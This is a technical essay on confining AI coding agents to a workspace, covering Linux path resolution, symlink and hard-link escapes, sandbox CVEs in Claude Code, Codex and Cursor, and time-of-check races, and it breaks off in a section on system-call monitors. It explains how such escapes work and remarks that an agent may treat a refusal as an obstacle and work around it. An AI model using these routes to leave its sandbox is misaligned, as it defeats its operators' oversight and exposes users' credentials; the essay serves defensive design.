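# Filesystem confinement against an AI agent that looks for escapes

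## How file names lead to files, and what confinement is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit them and run commands on a computer, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents for programmers. People who run them usually want the agent to work in one directory tree, its workspace, and to leave the rest of the disk alone, including passwords and keys, other projects and system settings. Filesystem confinement means enforcing that limit.

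Confinement is difficult because programs ask for files by name, using a path such as `/work/notes.txt`. The kernel, the core of the operating system that every program must go through to reach the disk, works out which file a path leads to only when a program asks for it. Anyone who can rearrange the directories along the path can change which file the program gets, and an agent that runs commands in its workspace can do this repeatedly.

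### From a path to a file

Take a Linux machine with these files on it (other Unix-like systems differ mostly in details):

```
/
├── work/                      the workspace
│   ├── notes.txt
│   ├── build/
│   │   └── v2/
│   │       └── out.log
│   └── latest -> build/v2     a symlink
├── home/
│   └── ana/
│       └── key.txt            outside the workspace
└── proc/                      the kernel's listing of running processes
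```

Ana has started an agent under her own account and wants it to stay inside `/work`. The file `key.txt` holds a credential that the agent should not read.

Every file has an inode, a record that holds metadata such as the file's owner and permissions, as Linux man-pages' *INODE(7)* explains. The file's name is stored separately, in a directory, which is essentially a list pairing names with inodes. The kernel finds the inode for a given path through path resolution, and Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* sets out the steps. A path that begins with a slash starts at the process's root directory. Any other path starts at the process's current working directory or at a directory the process already has open. The kernel then takes the components between the slashes one at a time. For each, it checks that the process has permission to search the current directory, looks up the name there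 and, if the name belongs to a directory, continues from that directory. If any component before the last is missing or is an ordinary file, resolution fails with an error. The last component need not be a directory, and it need not exist, since the program may be about to create it.

The component `..` means the parent directory, and the kernel interprets it this way whether or not the disk holds such an entry. So `/work/../home/ana/key.txt` starts with the name of the workspace but refers to Ana's key, which is outside the workspace. The root is the only directory where `..` has no effect, because `/..` is the same directory as `/`.

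The same path can lead two processes to different files, because the processes can have different root directories or different private sets of attached filesystems (mount namespaces).

### Links and mounts

A symlink is a small file that holds another path. When the kernel reaches one during the walk, it resolves that path and continues from wherever it ends. Brown's *Pathname lookup*, in the kernel documentation, describes the effect as an edit to the path, in which the link's text replaces the link's name and, if that text starts with a slash, everything before the name too. In Ana's tree, `/work/latest/out.log` leads to `/work/build/v2/out.log`. Less obviously, `/work/latest/..` leads to `/work/build` and not to `/work`, because the kernel is already in `/work/build/v2` when it reaches the `..`.

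One symlink can lead to another. Linux follows at most 40 in a single lookup, partly to catch loops and partly, as Brown reports, to stop users from keeping the processor busy with very long chains.

According to Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)*, a symlink can hold any path, including one that does not exist. The link grants no rights by itself, because the kernel applies the target's permissions to whichever process follows it. A symlink to `key.txt` is therefore useless to a process whose user cannot read that file. But Ana's agent runs under her account, so ordinary file permissions let it read whatever she can. Those permissions were meant to separate users from one another, so keeping the agent out of Ana's files requires another mechanism.

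A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode. The Linux man-pages describe it as indistinguishable from the original file, since neither name has priority over the other. Hard links cannot refer to directories or cross between filesystems, which limits their use for an escape. However, checking paths cannot reveal a hard link. If `/work` contained a hard link to the inode of `key.txt`, the link's path would stay inside the workspace even though it led to a file that was not meant to be there.

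A mount attaches a filesystem or directory tree at a point in the visible tree. The path of that point then leads to the root of whatever was mounted instead of to what was there before. A bind mount attaches a directory that is already visible elsewhere, so the same directory appears in two places. A path can enter a mounted tree by going down and leave it by going up with `..`. In practice, mounts differ from symlinks in who can create them. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes a file-opening interface in the programming language Go that follows this distinction. It defends against symlinks, which any ordinary user can create, but not against bind mounts, which require administrator rights.

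### Names change, open files do not

When a program opens a file, the kernel walks the path once and returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The program then reads and writes through that number instead of the path. According to Linux man-pages' *open(2)*, the descriptor still refers to the same file even if someone deletes the path or makes it lead to a different file.

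Suppose a program opens `/work/notes.txt`, and another process then renames the file and puts a symlink to `/home/ana/key.txt` under the old name. The first program continues to read the notes. If a second program then opens `/work/notes.txt` with Ana's rights and no other restrictions, it gets the key. Checking the name before the swap would not have revealed which file the second program would get.

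A program can also open a directory and keep the descriptor, which then serves as a directory handle. If someone renames `/work/build`, the handle still refers to the same directory, while the old path refers to nothing or to whatever has since taken that name. The Linux man-pages give this as a reason for having system calls that start from a handle. In their example, a program creates a file only if a companion file exists in the same directory. Between the check and the creation, someone can change where an earlier part of the path leads, so the new file is created in a different directory. If the program opens the directory first and does both steps from the handle, the check and the creation happen in the same directory.

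The directory tree can change even during a single lookup. Brown mentions a case in which one process moves a directory while the kernel is resolving a path that goes into it and back out through `..`. The lookup can then end up in the directory's new parent. The kernel uses locks and retries to keep such collisions from corrupting anything, but it does not generally guarantee that the tree stays unchanged during a lookup.

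A handle, or file descriptor, keeps referring to the same file or directory even after it is moved. If someone moves a directory out of `/work`, it stays open to every process that holds a handle to it. A process also passes its handles by default to the programs it starts, so a confined program can inherit a handle to an outside file and use the file without a path to it.

The `/proc` directory gives path names to open file handles. The kernel generates its files to describe running processes and does not store them on disk. They include an entry for every file that a process has open. Each entry looks like a symlink but is a magic link, which the kernel follows straight to the open file without walking through directories. A magic link can therefore reach a file that no ordinary path leads to any more, such as one deleted while a program was still using it. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*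 notes that a magic link can also lead out of a container, a group of processes with its own view of the files, if the open file lies outside. Attackers have used magic links in several exploits.

### What confinement has to prevent

"Confinement" also has an older, wider meaning. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it could not pass information to anyone but its caller. His list of possible leaks includes files, messages, the bill for the service, and the program's effect on the speed of the machine. He focused on these leaks and assumed that people already knew, well enough for practical purposes, how to stop a program from reading or modifying data it had no right to. For agents, that assumption is in question.

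Confinement here means that the agent cannot read, write or delete anything outside the permitted tree, either directly or through another program. A file counts as outside if all the names that led to it when the work began were outside the tree, even if someone later gives it a hard link in `/work`. The definition does not cover network access or covert signals through timing or load.

The clause about other programs resembles Lampson's rule that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. He recognized that some programs, including the kernel, have to stay unconfined and can be trusted only if they guard against misuse by their callers. A developer's machine has many unconfined programs. When Claude Code runs a shell command in its sandbox, the limits also apply to every process the command starts. But Anthropic lists several things that run outside the sandbox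 with the user's full access, including hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) and local servers that supply the agent with extra tools. If one of these acts on a file the agent has written, the agent may indirectly gain access that the sandbox denies it.

Actual products often set a looser limit than the definition. By default, Codex restricts writes to the workspace, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* defines to include temporary directories such as `/tmp`. It also makes a few paths within the workspace read-only, including the records of the version-control system Git. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to switch on, limits writing to the working directory by default but allows reading almost anywhere on the computer. An agent that reads `key.txt` under such a policy has not crossed the limit, because the policy allows that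 read. That is a reason to ask, of any reported escape, what limit the operator had set and whether the agent crossed it.

One product can also contain more than one boundary. Claude Code checks permission rules in its own process before running a built-in file tool, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox around shell commands. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, a sandbox rule against reading a file does not apply to the built-in reading tool.

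### Who is on the other side

How much a boundary has to withstand depends on what the other side can do while a check is in progress.

A hostile repository can only supply files. They may have odd names, contain misleading text or be symlinks that lead out of the workspace, but the repository cannot change them while a check is running. A careful program can therefore tell whether a path stays inside the workspace by following every symlink to its target, provided nobody else changes the tree in the meantime. The danger grows once someone runs code from the repository.

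That code is then a process inside the sandbox. It can create, rename, replace and delete anything in the directories it may write to, even between two steps of another program's check. For example, it can replace a directory with a symlink after the check has approved the directory. It normally cannot create mounts or alter anything outside the sandbox. Container software has faced this adversary for years. Sarai (2019), in *open*, proposed a new Linux system call with an option that keeps a lookup within a chosen directory, and wrote that the main need for this option came from programs that run containers, because they have to open paths in a container that might be malicious.

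While a check is running, a capable agent has no more power over the files than a fixed program has, but it can adapt between attempts. A fixed program does only what its author foresaw, whereas an agent can read the error message, look at how the system is mounted, guess what stopped it and write something different. It can learn from lookup errors alone whether a file is missing or forbidden. The agent need not be hostile to do this, since it may simply treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Claude Code has an official form of the same loop. Anthropic explains that when a command fails in the sandbox, Claude analyses the failure and may retry the command outside it, subject to approval rules that depend on the user's settings. Users can turn the retry off.

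### What it means for a boundary to hold

People mean different things when they say that a sandbox "holds". The strongest meaning is that it resists a whole class of attack by design, because a step that every attack in the class depends on cannot succeed, however often anyone tries. Such a claim has to specify the class. For example, the Go interface that Neil describes is meant to resist every escape by symlink on Unix systems, but it does not defend against a bind mount that an administrator has put in the wrong place.

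A boundary may instead resist known attacks. Its developers have closed every reported hole, which helps but is weak evidence that it will stop an attack nobody has reported. Or it may only make escape difficult, so that an attack still works but takes luck, time or rare skill. That can be enough against a script that tries once, but it protects much less against an agent that can try all night, and any estimate of the difficulty has to be revised as agents improve.

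Developers can choose from three kinds of boundary. Check-then-use approves a path in one step and opens the file by name in a later one. Capability-relative resolution starts the lookup from a directory handle, and the kernel refuses any step of the lookup that would leave that directory. Removal from view gives the agent a file tree without the outside files, so it has no path to them.

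## Checking a path as text

The simplest kind of check-then-use treats a path as text. Coding agents' built-in file tools often do this, and they run outside the sandbox that surrounds shell commands. The check is a prediction of where the kernel's lookup will end, and it can be wrong wherever the program's rules for interpreting paths differ from the kernel's.

Programs predict where a path leads in three main ways. A prefix comparison checks only whether the path starts with the name of the workspace. Lexical normalization first resolves `..` in the text, without reading the disk. Full canonicalization also follows symlinks, which requires reading the disk.

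To see the differences, suppose Ana's machine has three more items: a directory `/work-old` next to the workspace, a symlink `/work/shared` that points to `/home/ana`, and a file `/work/spare.txt` that is a hard link to the same inode as `key.txt`.

| Check | What a pass proves | Outside file it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix comparison with `/work` | The text of the path begins with those five characters | `/work-old/plan.txt` or `/work/../home/ana/key.txt` |
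| Lexical normalization, then comparison by whole components | The path stays in `/work` provided that none of its components is a symlink | `/work/shared/key.txt` |
| Canonicalization, then comparison by whole components | At the moment of the check, the path led to a place inside `/work` | `/work/spare.txt` |

### Prefix comparison

In a text comparison, a path is under a root only if it equals the root or begins with the root followed by a slash. If the check omits the slash, `/work-old` counts as part of `/work`.

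Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in 2025, catalogued as CVE-2025-54794, that let it access files outside its working directory. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) traces the flaw to matching path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. To exploit it, an attacker had to find or create a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, and also get untrusted content into the model's context. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) lists its severity as 7.7 out of 10.

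Developers often keep an older copy or a second version of a project beside the one they are working on, so the similarly named directory that this escape requires often exists. Such a directory may well contain credentials that someone deliberately removed from the workspace.

Adding the slash closes this gap but leaves another. The path `/work/../home/ana/key.txt` begins with `/work/` but still leads to Ana's key, because a prefix comparison treats `..` as ordinary text.

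### Lexical normalization

Normalization merges repeated slashes, drops every `.` component, and deletes each `..` together with the component before it. A relative path such as `notes.txt` first needs a working directory in front of it. The path `/work/../home/ana/key.txt` becomes `/home/ana/key.txt`, and a check that compares whole components then rejects it.

Checking a path as text is fast, gives the same answer whatever is on the disk, and works for files that do not exist yet. But the check handles `..` by deleting the component before it, which the kernel does not do, so the two can give different results after a symlink.

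Checking a path as text can wrongly refuse it or wrongly allow it. In Ana's tree, `/work/latest/../../notes.txt` leads to `/work/notes.txt`, because `latest` takes the kernel two levels below `/work` and the two `..` components bring it back up. Normalization turns the same path into `/notes.txt`, so the check refuses it. That error is only annoying, but wrongly allowing a path is dangerous, and it can happen without any `..`. The text of `/work/shared/key.txt` is already in normal form and inside the workspace, so the check allows it, and the kernel follows the symlink to Ana's key.

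Smarty, a widely used template engine for the web language PHP, has a security policy that limits templates to reading files in trusted directories. The code that enforced the limit called a function named `_realpath()`, which is easy to mistake for PHP's own `realpath()`. PHP's function follows symlinks, but Smarty's only normalized the text of the path, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-62992 in GCVE's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following*. A symlink in a trusted directory therefore passed the check, and the later read followed it to a file elsewhere. Anyone who could get such a link into a trusted directory, and get a template to refer to it, could read any file that the PHP process could read.

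Smarty's developers fixed this in August 2026 by calling the native function and comparing the result with the trusted directories. They advised users who could not update to give only trusted processes write access to those directories. That advice is reasonable for a web server, but it can't be applied to a coding agent's workspace because the agent needs to write files there.

Normalization also depends on knowing how the operating system reads a path. Windows accepts both backslashes and forward slashes as separators. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64107* describes a check in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, that recognized disguised paths to sensitive files when they were written with forward slashes but not with backslashes. The agent could therefore overwrite those files without asking the user. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64108* describes a related flaw caused by quirks in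 how NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, interprets names. In both cases the developers had assumed that their program would read a path the same way the operating system did. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 2.0.

### Rules that forbid particular files

Those Cursor checks protected a list of sensitive files. Claude Code similarly lets users write deny rules in its settings for files it must not access. Whether a check permits only a workspace or forbids certain files, it fails if it compares paths as text and ignores symlinks. A symlink gets past the first kind of check because its path matches the permitted workspace, and past the second because its path doesn't match the forbidden file.

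Anthropic has had to fix symlink flaws in Claude Code more than once. In October 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) reported that Claude Code did not account for symlinks when it checked deny rules, so it could access a forbidden file through a symlink it had access to. Version 1.0.120 fixed the flaw. Four months later, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described almost the same flaw in versions before 2.1.7, which could still read a file the user had forbidden, such as `/etc/passwd`, through a symlink. According to *The Symlink Whisperer* (CVE Reports, 2026), the program had validated the link's name but not its target.

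Neither official entry explains what the earlier fix missed. It may have covered only some routes to a file, a common shortcoming of such fixes. A product with separate tools for reading, searching and editing accepts paths in several places, and each needs the same check.

CVE Reports rates the later flaw's severity at only 2.3, far below the prefix flaw's, although both could let the model read a file its user had meant to keep from it. Severity scores also account for how an attack would happen and what else it could damage, so a low score does not mean the confinement worked.

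A deny rule is also weak because its author has to anticipate every way of reaching what it forbids. The problem is worse for lists of forbidden commands, because many commands can do the same job. Rashidi (2026) reports in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) tested 1,709 real command denylists and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

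### Canonicalization

Full canonicalization follows symlinks. Most programming languages have a function for this, often called `realpath`. It resolves the path much as the kernel would and returns a path to the same place with no symlinks or `..`. For `/work/shared/key.txt`, it returns `/home/ana/key.txt`, which fails the comparison.

The program needs to canonicalize the workspace root as well as the file. On macOS, `/var` is a symlink to `/private/var`. If a program canonicalizes a file in a workspace under `/var` and compares the result with the workspace's original path, they won't match, and the program will refuse every file in the workspace. Smarty's fix canonicalizes the trusted directories too, so installations that rely on symlinks keep working. A developer who skips this step will soon get complaints from users and may be tempted to loosen the check.

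Canonicalization can also fail, because the standard function returns an error if the file does not exist or if the process lacks permission to search a directory in its path. Agents often trigger the missing-file error because they frequently create new files. A program can instead canonicalize the parent directory, confirm that it lies in the workspace, and then have the kernel create the last component only if nothing already has that name, not even a symlink. If the parent does not resolve either, the program should reject the path.

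According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor canonicalized a path before writing to it, but if this failed, it used the original path and wrote without asking for approval. Cursor thus treated a path it couldn't resolve as harmless. A symlink located in the workspace could pass the check even if it led elsewhere. A malicious agent could use the error to write anywhere the user could, including over the helper program that applies Cursor's sandbox, and later commands would then run without the sandbox. The entry lists a severity of 9.3, and Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

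When a file does not exist, Smarty's corrected check falls back to normalizing the path as text. The risk is much smaller there because the check guards reads, and a missing file has no contents to reveal unless someone creates it before the read. The same fallback would be riskier in a check that guards writes, where the file normally doesn't exist yet.

Two research groups claim to have found CVE-2026-50549. According to Ravia's *DuneSlide* (2026), Cato AI Labs reported it on February 19, 2026, and Cursor rejected the report four days later, then reopened it and shipped the fix in version 3.0 on April 2. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, which is mostly about approval prompts that show a link's name instead of its target, lists the same CVE as reported to Cursor on February 27 and fixed on June 5. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), does not credit a finder. The dates are consistent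 with independent discovery. The two groups may date the fix differently because, by Ravia's account, the flaw received its CVE number on June 5.

Even when canonicalization succeeds, it cannot detect a hard link such as `/work/spare.txt`. Two advisories from 2026 on the GCVE page concern programs that had guarded against symlinks and overlooked this:

- ONNX, a format for exchanging machine-learning models, has a loading function that checked for symlinks but not hard links, so a malicious model could get it to read files from elsewhere on the victim's machine. Version 1.21.0 fixed this.
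- NLTK, a toolkit for processing human language, has a downloader that refused to unpack a file onto an existing symlink but accepted a hard link in the same position, and so overwrote a file outside its install directory. Version 3.10.3 fixed this.

The NLTK advisory recommends verifying writes at the level of inodes instead of names. An inode records how many names it has, so a program can tell that a file has a second name but not where that name is. Refusing every file with more than one name would be safe but would also block harmless files, such as the hard links Git normally creates to avoid copying data when it clones a repository from the same disk. Git cannot store a hard link in a repository, so although a cloned project can arrive with symlinks that lead outside, something on the machine has to create any hard links that do.

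### Who chooses the permitted root

All of these checks compare a path with a root, but none of them verifies the root itself. If the agent can choose the root, it can choose one that contains the path it wants, and even a perfect comparison won't stop it.

In 2025, a flaw in Codex allowed the model to move the boundary of its own sandbox. The model supplied a working directory along with each command. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a bug in the sandbox's configuration could make Codex treat that directory as the root of the writable area, even if it lay outside the folder where the user had started the session. The model could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission to do so, though the separate restriction on network access still held. Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, which affected versions 0.2.0 to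 0.38.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists its severity as 8.6.

OpenAI's fix, in version 0.39.0, bases the boundary on where the user started the session. It also canonicalizes that location, but the more important change is that the model no longer helps define the boundary. When the model asks to run a command in a particular directory, that directory is now checked against the boundary like any other path.

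Cursor's developers made the same mistake, which the Cato researchers reported in February 2026, five months after the Codex advisory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, Cursor's sandbox gave each command write access to its working directory, which the agent could set through a parameter. A malicious agent could therefore choose a sensitive location and write there, possibly replacing the sandbox's helper program, as in CVE-2026-50549. The two flaws have the same severity and were both fixed in Cursor 3.0, but their causes are unrelated. Better canonicalization would not have prevented CVE-2026-50548, because the root itself was wrong, whereas in CVE-2026-50549 the root was correct and the check failed when it hit an error.

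In older software, a command's working directory usually came from the user or a script the user had written, so there was little reason to distrust it. In an agent, the model can set it, and the model's choice may depend on a web page or a file it has just read. The same is true of any other setting that a program uses to work out the boundary.

Relative paths raise a smaller version of the problem. Whether `notes.txt` is in the workspace depends on which working directory the program prepends to it. If the check assumes `/work` but the command runs in a different directory, the program approves one file and the command opens another.

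### When a canonical-path check is sound

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the rule that programs must resolve symlinks before they validate a path, because otherwise a symlink in an authorized folder can lead out of it. This rule would have prevented several of the flaws above. It comes from work on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office tasks that works in a folder the user chooses.

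Any check that works on paths and permits symlinks has to resolve each path before validating it. Otherwise, resolution can replace the approved text with a path that nobody has examined. Smarty's original check failed this way because the kernel resolved the path later, when it opened the file. A program can also avoid the problem by refusing links. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, took roughly that approach in March 2026. Their tool for uploading files to a remote sandbox had followed symlinks, which allowed writes to arbitrary files on the remote machine. The fix rejects links that escape before the upload begins.

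Resolving a path before checking it is not sufficient, because the result is another path, and approving a path does not tie the approval to a particular file. Suppose a program resolves `/work/latest/out.log` to `/work/build/v2/out.log` and approves the result. When the program opens the approved path, the kernel looks up every component again. If someone has replaced `build` with a symlink since the check, the kernel follows the new link. Opening the resolved path is still better than opening the original, because the kernel does not have to follow the original path's symlinks a second time.

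Two conditions would make the check sound. The first is that nothing can change the tree between the check and the use. This includes mounts and every directory along the path, not only the file at the end. It also rules out changes from any source, whether they come from the agent's own commands, a background build tool, or a folder-syncing program.

The other condition is that the program uses the same object it checked. It has to open the path it approved, from the same root directory and with the same mounts visible. It also has to refuse access if canonicalization returns any error, and the file must not be a hard link to a file outside the allowed directory.

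If both conditions hold, the check works because where a path leads depends only on its text, the state of the tree and the process's view of that tree. If all three are the same at the check and at the use, both lookups reach the same file, which the program has already confirmed is in the workspace.

A tool can meet these conditions if it works on a read-only copy, or if it inspects a newly cloned repository before anyone has run code from it and while no other program is changing the files. A product could also try to create these conditions by pausing every process that can write to the workspace while its file tool checks and opens a file, but it would have to find all of those processes, including any that started outside the sandbox.

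Ordinary use of a coding agent does not meet the first condition, because a command the agent started earlier may still be changing the workspace while the file tool checks whether a path is safe.

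## Races between the check and the use

A race occurs when a program looks up a path to decide whether to allow access, then looks it up again to open the file, and what the path refers to changes in between. Both lookups can be correct when they happen, but the program wrongly relies on the first result still holding at the second. Security researchers call this flaw TOCTOU or TOCTTOU, short for time of check to time of use.

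Suppose Claude Code's file tool is about to read `/work/notes.txt`, and a process in the workspace replaces that file with a symlink to Ana's key. If the swap happens before the check, the tool follows the link, detects that the target is outside the workspace, and refuses to read it. If the swap happens after the tool has opened the file, it still reads the original notes. The tool reads the key only if the swap happens between the check and the open, because each looks up the path separately.

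The problem is older than symlinks. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, traces the definition of the problem to a 1974 article by W. S. McPhee on an IBM operating system. The paper also reports that the US government's vulnerability database listed 450 "symlink attack" flaws by September 2007, in programs including Firefox, OpenOffice and the compression tool gzip.

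### When the agent is the victim

Some research on AI agents uses the term "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) for a different problem, in which an agent looks something up, takes other steps, and then acts on the answer after the facts have changed. TOCTOU-Bench tests for this with 66 tasks. Combining several defences cut the share of runs with this problem from 12% to 8%. If each task counts once, that is a drop from about eight tasks to five, a modest gain on a small sample.

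Those defences protect an agent from stale information. In a confinement race, the agent or the code it runs makes the change, and the program guarding the files relies on stale information. An agent could recheck every fact before acting and still escape through such a race, so a good score on TOCTOU-Bench is no evidence that a sandbox can confine an agent.

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on agents' execution security includes only two on TOCTOU. Rashidi extends the idea further, to a flaw in how Claude Code started up. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Nothing has to change between two lookups for this to happen, because the program acts before the check is finished. Putting the steps in the right order fixes this flaw, but it would not prevent a race between steps that are already in order.

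### The classic case

The best-known file race involves Unix setuid programs, which run with the rights of their owner, often the administrator, instead of those of the person who starts them. A printing program might need the administrator's rights to add files to the print queue, but it should print only files that the user could read anyway. Otherwise it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its greater authority on someone else's behalf.

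In 1979, Unix gained the `access` system call, which lets a setuid program check whether the user who started it may use the file at a given path. The program calls `access` and, if the user has permission, calls `open`. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) explains why this fails. Each call is atomic, meaning it behaves as a single step, but the pair is not. If the user changes where the path leads after `access` has approved it, `open` opens a different file with the administrator's rights. A 1993 security advisory documented this race in the terminal program xterm. By 2004, the FreeBSD and Mac OS X manuals contained warnings never to use `access`.

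A coding agent's file tool can be in the position of the setuid program without any administrator rights. The tool runs under Ana's account, outside the sandbox, and can open her key. The agent's shell commands run inside the sandbox and may not be able to. If the tool approves a path and then opens it by name, the agent's commands are in the position of the Unix user.

### Finding races in source code

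*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions that must both hold for a race of this kind to be exploitable. The programming condition is that the code contains two steps, the second of which relies on what the first established about a file. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change what the file's name refers to between the two steps.

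A race is possible if the check and the use both refer to the file by its path. If the check opens the path and the use goes through the resulting file descriptor, this race can't happen, because no other process can make that descriptor refer to a different file.

Bishop and Dilger proved a rule for the environmental condition by induction on the length of the path. An untrusted user can change where a path leads if that user can change any one of its components. If a component is a symlink, the components of its target path count too. An administrator can keep the condition from holding for a web server's configuration file by making every directory above it read-only to others. An agent in its workspace cannot replace `/work`, but it can replace `build`, `v2` or `out.log`, so the environmental condition holds for practically every file it works on. The tool's developers can therefore remove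 only the programming condition.

Bishop and Dilger showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable race. They wrote a rough scanner that looked for pairs of calls using the same path variable, and ran it on the mail program sendmail. It flagged 24 places, and they confirmed five by hand. One let an attacker loosen the permissions on someone else's file. Sendmail's author fixed it by changing permissions through the open file instead of through its name.

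### Why checking more carefully is not enough

A programmer who cannot change the kernel might try to detect a swap by looking again after opening the file, or by comparing inodes before and after. Dean and Hu proved that no such arrangement can be certain to work. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The program can learn whether the user has permission only by asking about a path, not about an open file.
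- No call both checks permission and, in the same atomic step, returns a descriptor or another fixed reference to the file.
- The attacker can win every race.

The proof covers any sequence of calls, so it still applies when a program adds more checks. Some calls check permission, and the rest do other things, such as opening the file or reading its inode number. An attacker who wins every race can have a permitted file in place for each check and a forbidden file in place for every other call. Every check then succeeds, and because the other calls all act on the same forbidden file, comparing their results reveals no inconsistency.

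Dean and Hu noted that the argument extends to other races in which a program can't check and acquire something in one step. One example is canonicalizing a path and then opening the result by name.

Opening a file first and then inspecting the descriptor works for questions about the file itself, such as whether it is a directory, because the descriptor keeps referring to the same file. Permission is harder to check this way because it also depends on the directories along the path. Tsafrir and colleagues give the example of a file that anyone may read inside a directory that only its owner may enter, where the file's own metadata makes it look public. They also note that one inode can have several paths, some open to the user and some not. Checking whether a file is in the workspace is difficult for the same reason, since hard links can give one file paths both inside and outside it.

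### Making the attacker win many times

Dean and Hu accepted the first two assumptions and challenged the third. If an attacker wins a race only some of the time, a program can be written so that the attacker must win many in a row. Their program called `access` and `open` as usual, then repeated the pair *k* more times, each time confirming that it had opened the same file as before. An attacker has to switch files between every two consecutive calls, and so must win 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k*+1).

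They also measured how hard a single race was, with no repetition:

| Machine | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, one 500 MHz processor | 1,500,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 |
| FreeBSD, one 500 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 14 | about 1 in 71,000 |
| SunOS, one 40 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 | about 1 in 760 |
| Solaris, two 300 MHz processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 | about 1 in 8.5 |

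On one processor, the attacking program can act only while the kernel has paused the victim, and a faster processor makes a pause between the check and the use less likely. Two processors can run both programs at once. The last row is therefore the most relevant to an agent today, since even a cheap laptop has several processor cores.

Dean and Hu recommended *k* = 7, which requires the attacker to win 15 races. With *p* = 0.1, close to the worst rate they had measured, the chance of a successful attack is 10^−15. They never saw an attack on an unmodified program beat even one extra round, so they tested the formula by slowing the victim down to make each race easy to win. Out of 100,000 attempts on Linux, successes fell from 99,992 with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one and 550 with five. The decline was roughly exponential, as the formula predicts.

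A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) published a reply that reused Dean and Hu's title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack broke the assumption that an attacker has only a low chance of winning each race, and it defeated the recommended version in at least 92 of 100 trials on each of three operating systems.

Hu conceded that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" but maintained that the theory was still valid. That is fair, because the formula explains the failure. An attacker who wins half of all races wins 15 in a row about once in 33,000 tries, but one who wins 99% of them succeeds 86% of the time. Repetition multiplies the difficulty of a single race, so it adds little protection when the attacker is almost certain to win each one.

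Borisov and colleagues recommended that a setuid program instead start a helper process, which permanently gives up the administrator's rights, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the open descriptor back. The kernel checks permission as part of opening the file, so there is no second lookup to race against. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for the defeated scheme with *k* = 7.

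Giving up administrator rights would not help Ana's file tool, because her own rights are the problem. The equivalent fix would be a helper that opens files under the same restrictions as the agent's shell commands.

### A stronger defence, also defeated

In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues tried to fix the defense based on repeated checks. Dean and Hu's program had looked up the whole path in every round. Theirs resolved the path itself, one component at a time, and finished all its repeated checks on one component before moving to the next. This was meant to keep each interval between check and use short, whatever path the attacker supplied.

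The test gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Just before each step, the defending program announced it through memory that both programs could read. The test was run 2,904 times on each of five multiprocessor machines, with various settings and up to six attackers at once. The highest chance of an attack winning a single round was nearly 6%.

They then estimated how long an attack would take. If a round lasts time *t* and the attacker wins it with probability *p*, the expected time until *k* wins in a row is about *t*/*p*^*k*. For files on a local disk, the shortest estimate on any machine was a little over a month with *k* = 7 and 53 years with *k* = 9. For files on a network drive, the shortest estimate with *k* = 9 was less than ten months.

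The 53-year estimate for nine wins in a row comes from measuring single rounds and multiplying, so it holds only if an attacker's chance of winning each round stays as low as it was in the tests. Dean and Hu's defence failed in 2005 because an attacker could win each round almost every time. Tsafrir and colleagues said that their experiments were not a proof, and that their defence was sound only if attackers could not consistently slow the defender down.

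*Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009), by Cai and colleagues, defeated this defence too, along with a 2003 kernel detector that suspended processes caught interfering with another program's file operations. Cai and colleagues argued that any such detector will protect a program imperfectly unless it has a model of that program. The calls that reach the kernel do not show which of them the program is using as a check. Detecting races from outside the program is therefore a doubtful substitute for removing them from an agent's file tool.

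Tsafrir and colleagues had also sketched a version that does not depend on chance. As the program walks down the path, it opens each component, reads the owner and permissions from the open object, and uses them to determine whether the user may continue. The theorem does not apply to this version because the program no longer checks permission by name. *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution* develops the approach further. The program must, however, reproduce the kernel's permission rules correctly. For confinement, Linux's later system call `openat2` removes that requirement because the kernel enforces the limit during its own lookup.

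### Monitors that inspect system calls

Some sandboxes leave the confined program unchanged and run a monitor outside it. Whenever the program makes a sensitive system call, the monitor examines the arguments and allows or refuses the call. This approach is appealing because nearly everything a program does to files goes through system calls.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong during years of work on one such monitor, Janus. When a confined program asked to open a file, a module in the kernel put the program to sleep and notified Janus, which ran as an ordinary process. Janus checked the request against its policy, and if it approved, the kernel carried out the call.

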